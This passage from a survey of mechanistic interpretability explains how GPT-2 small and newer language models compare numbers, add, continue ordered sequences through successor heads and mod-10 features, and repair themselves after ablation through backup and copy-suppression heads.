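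The broader pattern recurs in other models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the name task in six models, including LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2, and identified small parts of the residual stream at the second mention of the subject and at the final token. Removing both reduced the models' ability to choose the right name almost to chance. GPT-2 small detects the repetition at the first of these positions and uses that information at the second, but this similarity doesn't establish that the other models use the same kinds of heads.

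The best-supported interpretation is that detecting repetition, directing attention and copying are general operations, which the name task combines in a specific way. In GPT-2 small and medium, individual heads perform these operations across several tasks, so the circuit looks like a reusable routine. In larger models, the operations seem to persist more consistently than the division of them among fixed groups of heads.

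## How language models compare numbers: the greater-than circuit (2023 to 2026)

The induction and name-mover circuits both end with attention heads copying a token from the prompt. Copying doesn't help when a model has to produce a number larger than an earlier one, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that GPT-2 small relies on its late MLPs for this. Wang and colleagues had not analysed the MLPs in the name-mover circuit.

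### Predicting when a war ended

A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues filled the template with 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. They left out years that the tokeniser keeps whole, such as 1700, because the token "17" is never followed by the token "00" in ordinary text.

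Many answers are right, so a logit difference between two tokens is not a suitable measure. The researchers used two others, where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y and s is the start year:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over years y > s − Σ p(y) over years y ≤ s

cutoff sharpness = p(s + 1) − p(s − 1)

If a model gives 90% of its probability to later years and 10% to the rest, its probability difference is 80%. A model that always answered 99 would score perfectly on this measure without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would show the failure. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its top prediction was always a later year.

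The probability the model gives to later years falls off 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because few wars or pilgrimages in the training data lasted longer. The behaviour therefore combines a comparison with some knowledge of how long events last.

### How the start year reaches the MLPs

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching with altered prompts whose start year always ends in 01. A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will then make years after 01 more likely, including many wrong answers.

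Working backwards from the logits, they found that MLPs 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 have the largest direct effects. An MLP only receives input from its own position, so attention heads have to move the start year there. Head 9.1 does this for MLP 9, and six earlier heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11) do it for MLP 8.

At the final "17", these heads attend to "32", and their output raises the logit of "32" more than any other token's. Since "32" is a wrong answer, Hanna and colleagues interpret this output as marking the start year for later components. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the name-mover circuit, and this prompt contains the pattern that induction heads match, an earlier "17" followed by "32". This step may therefore be ordinary induction, with the MLPs turning the copied year into a range of later ones.

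The researchers converted each MLP's output into logits to see which years it raises. They also patched its direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLPs separately, and measured how much performance fell:

| MLP | What its output does to the logits | Drop from patching the direct path | Drop from patching paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Changes mainly the start year itself | 14% | 39% |
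| 9 | Raises the years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises the years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after it | Its only route | No later MLP |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the others, while MLPs 9, 10 and 11 carry out the comparison together.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit alone by giving the model the altered prompt everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and the cutoff became slightly sharper (8%). This is a harder test than mean ablation, because the rest of the model promotes years after 01 instead of contributing an average. They then traced the circuit back to the input tokens, which added MLPs 0 to 3 and three first-layer heads. The extended circuit had a probability difference of 71.5%.

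In the reverse test, the circuit received the altered prompt and the rest of the model received the original. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. It is negative because a model given 01 as the start year assigns more probability to the years soon after 01, and most of these come before the real start year. The output therefore follows the year the circuit receives. These tests don't rule out other circuits that could pass them, and automated searches have since returned different circuits for the same task.

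### Inside MLP 10

MLP 10 has the largest direct effect of the MLPs that Hanna and colleagues measured separately, so they examined its 3,072 neurons. The contribution of neuron n to the logit of year y is

cₙ(s, y) = aₙ(s) · wₙ(y)

Here aₙ(s) is the neuron's activation, which depends on the start year s. The output profile wₙ(y) comes from the model's weights and is the same for every prompt. The activation can only scale the profile or flip its sign. A single neuron therefore can't compute greater-than, which needs a cutoff at 32 for one prompt and at 60 for another.

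Several neurons can do it together. Suppose there are three neurons, A, B and C, with cutoffs at 25, 50 and 75. Each one has a fixed profile that adds 1 to the score of every year above its cutoff and subtracts 1 from the score of every other year. A neuron's activation is 1 when the start year equals its cutoff, and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 25 years. Their contributions add up as follows:

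| Start year | Activations of A, B, C | Score of 00–25 | Score of 26–50 | Score of 51–75 | Score of 76–99 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −1 | +0.44 | +1 | +1 | Raises 26 to 32 |
| 40 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | −1 | −0.20 | +1 | +1 | Lowers 41 to 50 |
| 50 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | None |
| 60 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | −1 | −1 | +0.20 | +1 | Raises 51 to 60 |
| 70 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 | −1 | −1 | −0.60 | +1 | Lowers 71 to 75 |

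The cutoff moves from 25 to 50 to 75 as the start year grows, although no profile changes. Scores have the wrong sign only for years near the start year, and adding neurons with cutoffs in between would reduce these mistakes.

The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important one raises the scores of late years regardless of the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, and the tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is close to 99. Most other neurons have almost no effect when patched. Summed, the top ten produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a much sharper one.

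Linear algebra suggests why a sharp cutoff takes so many neurons. Each neuron's contributions form a rank-one table, with a row for each start year and a column for each output year. The table for an exact step at each of 97 start years has rank 97, so reproducing it takes at least about 97 neurons. Fewer can be enough if later years only have to score higher than earlier ones and don't all have to score the same.

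### Replacing the neurons with sparse features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried to describe MLP 10 more simply by training a substitute for it. A transcoder is a wider layer that imitates an MLP while keeping most of its own units, called features, switched off:

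z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

TC(x) = W₂z + b₂

The vector x is the MLP's input, and z holds the feature activations. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit YY, and looked at the features whose activations varied most. The top features respond to start years in a certain range, promoting later years as completions and suppressing earlier ones. They are more like the three invented neurons above than like the real ones.

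The model's weights also support this description, independently of any particular prompt. The researchers traced the connections from features of the first MLP, through head 9.1, to these features of MLP 10. The most strongly connected features of the first MLP had two-digit numbers among the tokens they respond to most. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

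Dunefsky and colleagues compared the transcoder's features with MLP 10's neurons by keeping only the k features or neurons whose activations varied most across the prompts and setting the rest to zero. For k below 24, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of them recovered most of the performance. Adding the 24th feature, which raises all two-digit years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even without it, the transcoder didn't match the original model. The transcoder is also bound to favour a short description because its training penalises activity. The result therefore shows that a few range features approximate MLP 10 well, but not that the layer contains nothing else.

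### Prompts that trigger the circuit

A general greater-than circuit should work outside sentences about wars. Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on other prompts and checked whether the year circuit was responsible for the results. The percentages are the share of the model's performance that the original circuit recovers on its own:

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | Contribution of the year circuit |
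|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
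| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | Other components |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Numbers on both sides of YY | Other components |

The results on the first three prompts are evidence for a general procedure. The circuit works even for prices, which are unrelated to time. It is less effective on its own for the rising sequence, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads brings the recovery to 90.3%.

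The correct answers to the fourth and fifth prompts are smaller numbers, since a war starts before it ends and BC years count down. The circuit still makes larger numbers more likely, and patching it improves the model's answers. On the sixth prompt, the circuit would have given the right answer, but the model doesn't use it.

These failures mostly concern when the model uses the circuit. On the fourth and fifth prompts, the model still correctly finds numbers above YY, but the sentence doesn't call for them. A cue seems to trigger the circuit, perhaps two years that share their first digits, which usually appear in ascending order in ordinary text. The circuit is also active on sequences of random four-digit numbers with the same first two digits. When the sequence is short, GPT-2 small mostly continues it with a number larger than the last one, a bias that successor heads share. The bias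 fades as the sequence gets longer, and by 20 numbers the model chooses a smaller number about half the time.

If the MLPs compare magnitudes, their input vectors should represent the order of the years, and the MLPs should depend on that order. Hanna and colleagues easily found the order by projecting these inputs onto their two directions of greatest variation, where the start years lined up along a curve from early to late. The relevant heads' outputs showed the same pattern, and most of the order was already present in the model's stored token vectors.

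They had much less success showing that the model uses it. Removing the directions they had found changed performance very little. They then used a stronger method to remove everything about the start year that a linear formula could read from the heads' outputs. This lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the MLPs can evidently identify the start year in some other way.

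The circuit could therefore be a lookup table, in which attention heads bring the start year to MLPs that have memorised which years come after it. Such a table could give the correct answer for every start year in the test without representing numerical order.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and generalisation. The model fails at "less than" and "equal to", and the ordered vectors have only a weak causal role, which is evidence against a general grasp of numbers. But the circuit identifies the relevant number in several kinds of sentence and then retrieves a suitable range of answers, which takes more than recalling memorised sentences. The transcoder result fits this conclusion, because a feature that covers a range of start years is more compact than a separate entry for each year but less precise than a comparison of exact values.

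### Comparing quantities with units

GPT-2 small only had to compare two-digit tokens. Sasaki and colleagues gave newer models a harder comparison, in which each number has a unit. A typical question is "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They tested five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. They also tested two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

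The right answer depends on what they call the quantity margin. If the quantities have numbers r₁ and r₂ and units u₁ and u₂, and S(u) is the size of a unit on a common scale, then

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log S(u₁) − log S(u₂))

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. With base-10 logarithms and the metre as the common scale, the example works out as follows:

- number difference: log 110 − log 1.2 = 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96
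- unit difference: log 0.01 − log 1 = −2
- margin: 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

1.2 m is larger than 110 cm, but only by about 9%, because 110 is much larger than 1.2, a metre is much larger than a centimetre, and the two differences almost cancel. If the first quantity were 130 cm, the margin would be about +0.03 and the right answer would change, but the larger number would still be on the left and the larger unit on the right. A model that kept only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit would therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

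All the models were accurate when the margin was large and became much less accurate as it approached zero. This was true for lengths and masses, and for metric and imperial units. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder. A model that converted units correctly but imprecisely would also make mistakes near the boundary, so the drop in accuracy there isn't enough alone to show that the models use heuristics.

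To tell these explanations apart, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, using the average log-probability per token of each. They fitted linear regressions to predict this preference from different sets of cues. Here is the share of variance each regression explained on new examples, for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

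| What the regression knows | All examples | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| The two differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Only which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The 0.022 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted each regression to examples with all sizes of margin, and a straight line fitted in this way would also do badly near zero for a perfect model, whose preference should switch abruptly from one side to the other. The 0.763 is more informative. Near the boundary, when the units differ, the larger number is always on the opposite side from the larger unit, and the right answer can be on either side. Knowing which side has which would then tell you little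 about the answers of a perfect model, but it predicts the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base well. (When the units are the same, the larger number does give the right answer, so part of the 0.763 could come from correct comparisons.)

The third regression in the table uses the full values of both differences and can weight them unequally, but it explains only 0.063 of the variance near the boundary. Unequal weights alone therefore can't explain the model's preferences. The model seems to rely too much on the direction of each difference and too little on its size.

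Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the two differences affect the model's answers. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which parts of a model's internal vector correspond to chosen variables, to look for one part that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference. They replaced the number part with its value from a second prompt and the unit part with its value from a third, then checked whether the model gave the correct answer for the new combination.

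At the last token of the second unit, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the required answer in 88 to 94% of cases at the four layers with exact reported results, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing parts meant to carry the two quantities on a common scale, or the four original numbers and unit sizes, worked less well at every reported layer. The same ordering held at most layers in the other models and in all five unit settings for Qwen3-4B-Base.

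This is good evidence that the models represent a number difference and a unit difference separately, but it doesn't show that they combine them crudely, because the required answer in the experiment was the sign of the exact sum, which is the correct rule. The evidence that the cues are coarse comes from the regressions and the models' mistakes.

Sasaki and colleagues say that their account doesn't uniquely identify the models' mechanism and that linear regressions may miss interactions between cues. They describe a procedure but didn't look for the heads and MLPs that carry it out, so it is unknown whether these models use anything like the neurons in GPT-2 small.

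The finding applies to models that answer immediately. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at a few outputs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes out its reasoning first. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, its output also described the second as tiny. A model can thus convert units exactly in writing even if its immediate answers depend on rough cues. However, the researchers examined only the text of these outputs, not the computation behind them.

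### The dispute over arithmetic

Researchers have a similar disagreement about how models add. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models use a bag of heuristics. They studied the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). In Llama3-8B, the circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. For "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first operand or to a particular remainder. Many neurons each slightly raise the score of the correct token, 158, and no single neuron determines the answer. Removing all the neurons for one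 pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a single procedure instead. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that the models represent a number as a position on a line and on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 37 + 48, adding the angles on the circle with period 10 gives the angle for 5, the last digit of 85. In GPT-J, heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the final position, MLPs 14 to 18 combine them, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert the result into logits. When the researchers changed one of the numbers and then patched in only the fitted line and circles for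 the original, the right answer's logit rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the full vector. The same representation did worse than a generic statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They may be describing the same process at different levels. For instance, a neuron that responds to even results could be part of what reads the circle with period 2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, from a small qualitative study, that many heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits for individual digits. There is also some evidence of a general procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that this model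 uses the same base-10 mechanism to add months, weekdays and hours. But a general procedure can still be unreliable. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, so if it does add angles, it often does so too imprecisely to produce the correct number.

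## Successor heads, which step to the next item in a sequence (2023)

To continue a list, from 4 to 5 or from Monday to Tuesday, a model must know the order of the items. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found single attention heads that take this step in several kinds of sequence. Unlike induction heads, which can promote "Tuesday" after "Monday" only if that pair has already appeared in the text, successor heads store the order in their weights and can promote "Tuesday" the first time it is needed.

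### Reading the next item from the weights

To find out whether a head writes the next item after attending to a token, Gould and colleagues multiplied together the parts of the model that lead from a token through that head to the logits:

successor matrix = U · OV · MLP₀(E)

As before, E holds the vectors of the tokens and U turns the final stream into logits. MLP₀ is the model's first MLP. The matrix has a column for each input token, which lists the logits the head would contribute if it attended only to that token. For "Monday", the steps are:

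1. E supplies the stored vector for "Monday".
2. The first MLP transforms this vector.
3. The head's OV matrix turns the result into the vector that the head would write at the current position.
4. U converts that vector into logits, and "Tuesday" gets a higher one than any other day.

Apart from the first MLP, this is the same product as an induction head's copy matrix. But if the items are in order, a successor head's largest entries lie one step off the diagonal instead of on it.

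The analysis has to include the first MLP because later heads receive its output. Ameisen and Batson (2024, *Circuits Updates*) repeated the analysis at Anthropic on an 18-layer model and saw the vectors for ordered items change sharply between the embedding and the output of this MLP. They describe their results as preliminary.

The successor score summarises the matrix in one number:

successor score = items whose successor gets the highest logit / items tested

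The comparison covers only other items from ordered sequences, so the head doesn't have to rank "Tuesday" above every word in the vocabulary. Ameisen and Batson used numerals, Roman numerals, number words, letters, days and months. The best head mapped about 80% of these items to their successors. It also gave fairly high logits to the equivalent items in other sequences, so "1" promoted "two", "second" and "February" as well as "2".

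In GPT-2 small, the best successor head is 9.1, which is also part of the greater-than circuit. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) gives it a successor score of 87.37% on the numerals from 1 to 97, compared with an average of 3.29% for all heads. The head's copy score is 59%. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so they must count a token that appears anywhere among the head's top few outputs. By this standard, head 9.1 often promotes both the input number and the one after it.

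### The mod-10 features

A head could take these steps by storing a separate entry for every pair, one for Monday and Tuesday, another for 4 and 5, and so on. It would need fewer entries if different sequences represented an item's place in the same way. Gould and colleagues looked for a shared representation in the output of the first MLP, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector v(t) as a sum of a few directions, called features:

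v(t) ≈ Σ aᵢ(t) · fᵢ

For any one token, most of the amounts aᵢ(t) are zero. Some features depend on the last digit of an item's place in its sequence. For instance, f₅ is active for 5, 15 and 25, as well as "fifth" and May, the fifth month. Gould and colleagues call these mod-10 features, because the last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict an item's place modulo 10 from its vector, and it was right for 94 of 102 test items. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so it is more important to test whether changing a feature changes the head's output.

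Take the vector for "fifth". On this account it contains f₅, which gives the place, and something else that marks the token as an ordinal word. The researchers replaced one mod-10 feature with another:

v("fifth") − f₅ + f₇ ≈ v("seventh")

When they passed the edited vector through the successor head, the head promoted "eighth" instead of "sixth". The edit changed the position but not the kind of sequence, since the head still promoted an ordinal word rather than "8" or "August". Ameisen and Batson found something similar when they broke down the matrices of all the heads in their model into common patterns. One pattern moves to the next item but loses some of the information about which sequence it is in, while others pick out a sequence but lose the position in it.

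Editing works much better for some sequences than for others. It gave the expected result in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but in only 53% for months, which is still far above the 8% or so expected from picking a month at random. Gould and colleagues also report failures for days and letters, and for January and December.

Simple arithmetic suggests why some of these cases are hard. Suppose the head did nothing except replace each mod-10 feature with the next one, with f₀ following f₉. Counting Monday and January as 1, this rule would give:

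| Item | Its feature | Feature after one step | True successor | Feature of the true successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | f₅ | f₆ | 26 | f₆ |
| 29 | f₉ | f₀ | 30 | f₀ |
| September | f₉ | f₀ | October | f₀ |
| December | f₂ | f₃ | January | f₁ |
| Sunday | f₇ | f₈ | Monday | f₁ |

The rule works for ordinary numbers, provided something else tracks the tens. It fails wherever a sequence restarts before a multiple of ten. The features also can't distinguish January from November, or February from December, because the numbers of those months end in the same digit. A head that handles all the months correctly therefore needs further information about them.

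Days have a representation of their own, which may be why mod-10 features work poorly for them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that in Mistral and Llama models, the vectors for the seven days lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, as do those for the twelve months. This arrangement alone doesn't show that a successor head moves to the next day by rotating the vector a seventh of a full circle.

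Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the positions between days on the circle. They moved a day's vector around the circle at a constant speed, early in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how the later layers responded. The response changed little near each day and quickly in between. Including a time of day in the prompt, such as an early or late hour, moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The days therefore behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuum. A successor head could work with either arrangement, since it only has to map each day to the next.

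### A bias towards larger numbers

Gould and colleagues found that the successor head's weights tend to give higher logits to numbers above the input than to numbers below it, even when neither is the successor. After reading 40, for example, the head tends to favour 60 over 20, although finding the successor would not require this. Ameisen and Batson saw the same pattern in their model, where the best successor head almost always suppressed earlier items of the same sequence.

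The bias may explain why some outputs in the editing experiments are exactly 10 too high. For example, replacing f₉ with f₁ in the vector for 29 should make the head act as if it had read 21, and promote 22. However, if part of the vector still indicates a number near 29, the bias would work against 22, which is too small, but not against 32, which also ends in the right digit.

Mod-10 features can't produce this bias by themselves, because 7, 17 and 97 all share f₇. The head must also read something about size, but it's unclear what, even in newer models. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied how two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B represent a number's order of magnitude. A linear probe for magnitude explained 54 to 69% of the variance on new examples. But the averages for different magnitudes weren't in order, and none of the 20 sparse-autoencoder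 features that varied most with magnitude in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily with it. They didn't examine successor heads, so this is only indirect evidence about what such a head could read.

Successor heads' bias toward larger numbers is often useful for predicting text, although it departs from the rule "output the next item". Dates or page numbers in a list usually go up, but not always by one, so a head that allows for larger steps will lower the loss on more lists than a strict successor head would.

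### Ordinary text and acronyms

The successor matrix shows what a head would write if it attended to an item. To see what the head does in practice, Gould and colleagues studied a successor head in a Pythia model on natural text. They identified predictions that the head improved and sorted them by how it improved them.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction in loss. Gould and colleagues report only shares like this one, so the result doesn't show how much worse the model would be overall without the head. On numbered lists, where the next token is the next number, the head was important in all 64 examples they tested.

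Much of the head's remaining help with prediction came from tasks unrelated to order, such as completing acronyms. When it attends to "Defense", for example, it can promote "OSD", short for Office of the Secretary of Defense. In other cases it copied an earlier token or promoted a number larger than one already in the text. Gould and colleagues call this interpretable polysemanticity, meaning that the head does several things, each of which a person can describe.

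Of the head's behaviors, completing acronyms fits the idea of a crisp circuit least well. Copying and promoting larger numbers could be loose versions of succession, and the weights already show signs of both, but no obvious rule produces both "Tuesday" from "Monday" and "OSD" from "Defense". The successor score can't detect the acronym behavior because it tests only ordered items, just as the induction score tests only repeated tokens.

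### Base-10 features in newer models

Recent work has looked more at how models represent ordered items than at successor heads themselves. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months in a circle and might have moved six places around it.

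They showed this by moving part of the model's internal vector from a question about months into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the sum from the months question, 14 in this example, or sometimes 114. Counting either answer as a success, the method worked in over 60% of cases. It often worked even when the model had answered the original question wrongly, which suggests that the model had computed the right sum but failed to convert it back into a month.

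The sum depends on features with periods of 2, 5 and 10, among others, the same kind of last-digit information that Gould and colleagues found. Here, however, 28 neurons in a single MLP perform much of the computation. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing every other neuron in that MLP left it at 86%. On questions about days, months and hours with steps of at most one full cycle, most of the model's errors came when the answer had to wrap around to the start, as in "two months after December". The simple mod-10 rule can also give wrong answers in these cases.

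This is good evidence that one large model uses base-10 features for months, days and hours as well as for numbers. It is weaker evidence about successor heads, because the questions specify how many steps to take, and a model may use a different mechanism to find the next item. Feucht and colleagues also didn't work out how the model converts 14 into February.

The features could be common partly because of how people write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They found the same periods in how often each number occurs in the training text.

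They also proved that a strong period-10 pattern doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a probe did well on the transformer and no better than chance on the LSTM. The pattern alone therefore doesn't establish mod-10 features, and the probes and edits of Gould and colleagues remain the better evidence for them.

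### The five questions for successor heads

In the last step of the procedure, the head raises the logit of the item that follows the one it attends to. The successor matrix does not describe how the head finds the right item to attend to. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," for example, the head has to attend to "Wednesday" and not to "Monday".

These heads don't always follow the rule, so under the strict definition they are heuristics, though good ones. Even the best head in the Anthropic model got about a fifth of the items wrong, and the second best got only about 60% right. The second head's mistakes were systematic. It tended to output an item from a related sequence, mixing up numerals with number words, or days with months.

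The weights also give little evidence about whether the head is sufficient alone. A high successor score means that the head would promote the right item if it attended to the right position. The rest of the model must still direct its attention there, and its output must be large enough to affect the prediction.

To measure how much each head matters, Ameisen and Batson ran their model on whole sequences and mean-ablated one head at a time. Their three best successor heads ranked first, third and fifth by how much ablating them lowered the logit of the correct next item. The second- and fourth-ranked heads were in earlier layers and had low successor scores, so they may help by preparing information for the successor heads or for MLPs. A faster method that estimates these effects without ablation gave the same top head but matched the other rankings poorly. The rankings show the heads' relative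 importance, but not whether ablating one stops the model from continuing the sequence.

The strongest part of the case for successor heads is that they recur across models. *Successor Heads* reports them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. Gould and colleagues present this, along with the mod-10 features they found across architectures and sizes, as evidence for weak universality, the idea that different models learn similar representations and components but implement them differently in detail. There are exceptions even within a family, since they found no successor head in GPT-2 Large. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose heads by where they attend instead of by their weights, and found that three models, each with about a billion active parameters, rely on different heads to continue a sequence.

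## Backup heads and self-repair after ablation (2022 to 2026)

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can still pick the recipient's name without the three name movers that normally copy it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average logit difference of 2.57 in favour of the right name, and removing all three heads reduced it by only 0.28. Later components change their output after the ablation and make up for most of the removed heads' contribution, which researchers call self-repair. The weights stay fixed, so this differs from the compensation during training that let induction heads form without their most influential texts.

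Wang and colleagues reported a logit difference of 3.56 for the same unaltered model, and the gap is probably due to the prompts. They used 15 templates with the names in both orders, while Gong and colleagues drew four samples of 96 prompts each from one template, in which the recipient's name always comes first. Gong and colleagues removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero, which reduced the logit difference by 11%, while Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs with averages, which reduced it by 5%.

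### Which heads make up the loss

Gong and colleagues measured how much each head directly raises the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one, before and after removing the name movers:

| Components | Direct contribution before | Direct contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
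| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the total because MLPs also contribute. The backup name movers roughly triple their contribution but account for only about half of the repair. The rest comes from heads not on the list of backups, including the two negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right name.

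Removing one group of heads at a time understates how much the groups matter together. Removing the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as removing the name movers alone. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues got by adding up the effects of removing each of the 11 heads separately. Even then, about half of the original logit difference remained.

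### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what the negative name movers do. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found that it lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", the procedure is:

1. Earlier components predict "love", which already appears in the prompt.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" to "love", because "love" is the current prediction.
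3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Two matrices summarise these steps, much as two matrices summarise an induction head. As before, E holds the token vectors, MLP₀ is the first MLP, and U turns the final stream into logits:

attention matrix = U · QK · MLP₀(E)

suppression matrix = U · OV · MLP₀(E)

The attention matrix scores how well each predicted token matches each token that could appear in the prompt. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match for a predicted token is the token itself. The suppression matrix gives the head's effect on every logit when it attends to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token's logit is among the ten that fall the most.

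The head responds mainly to what the model predicts, not to the token at the current position. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so the head might have been attending to tokens that resemble the current one. McDougall and colleagues tested this by putting the first MLP's output on both sides of the attention matrix, and the match became much weaker.

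To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. For each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted there. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from averaging out the head's direct effect completely:

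share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the whole effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. Few components of a pretrained model have been described this completely, since the test covers a broad sample of web text rather than one kind of prompt. However, the test covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain precisely when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

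Copy suppression produces self-repair without any head replacing another's function. Suppose the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary" by 1.5 because the name movers strongly predict it. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads might lower the logit by only 0.5. This weaker suppression offsets 1.0 of the logit lost through the ablation.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the self-repair by dividing the change in its direct contribution by the total change among the later heads. Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. Their share was this large because their contributions started out strongly negative and could increase a lot.

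Backup heads respond in the opposite way:

| Kind of head | When the name movers promote a name | When researchers remove the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to the name and lowers its logit | Attends less to it and lowers its logit less |
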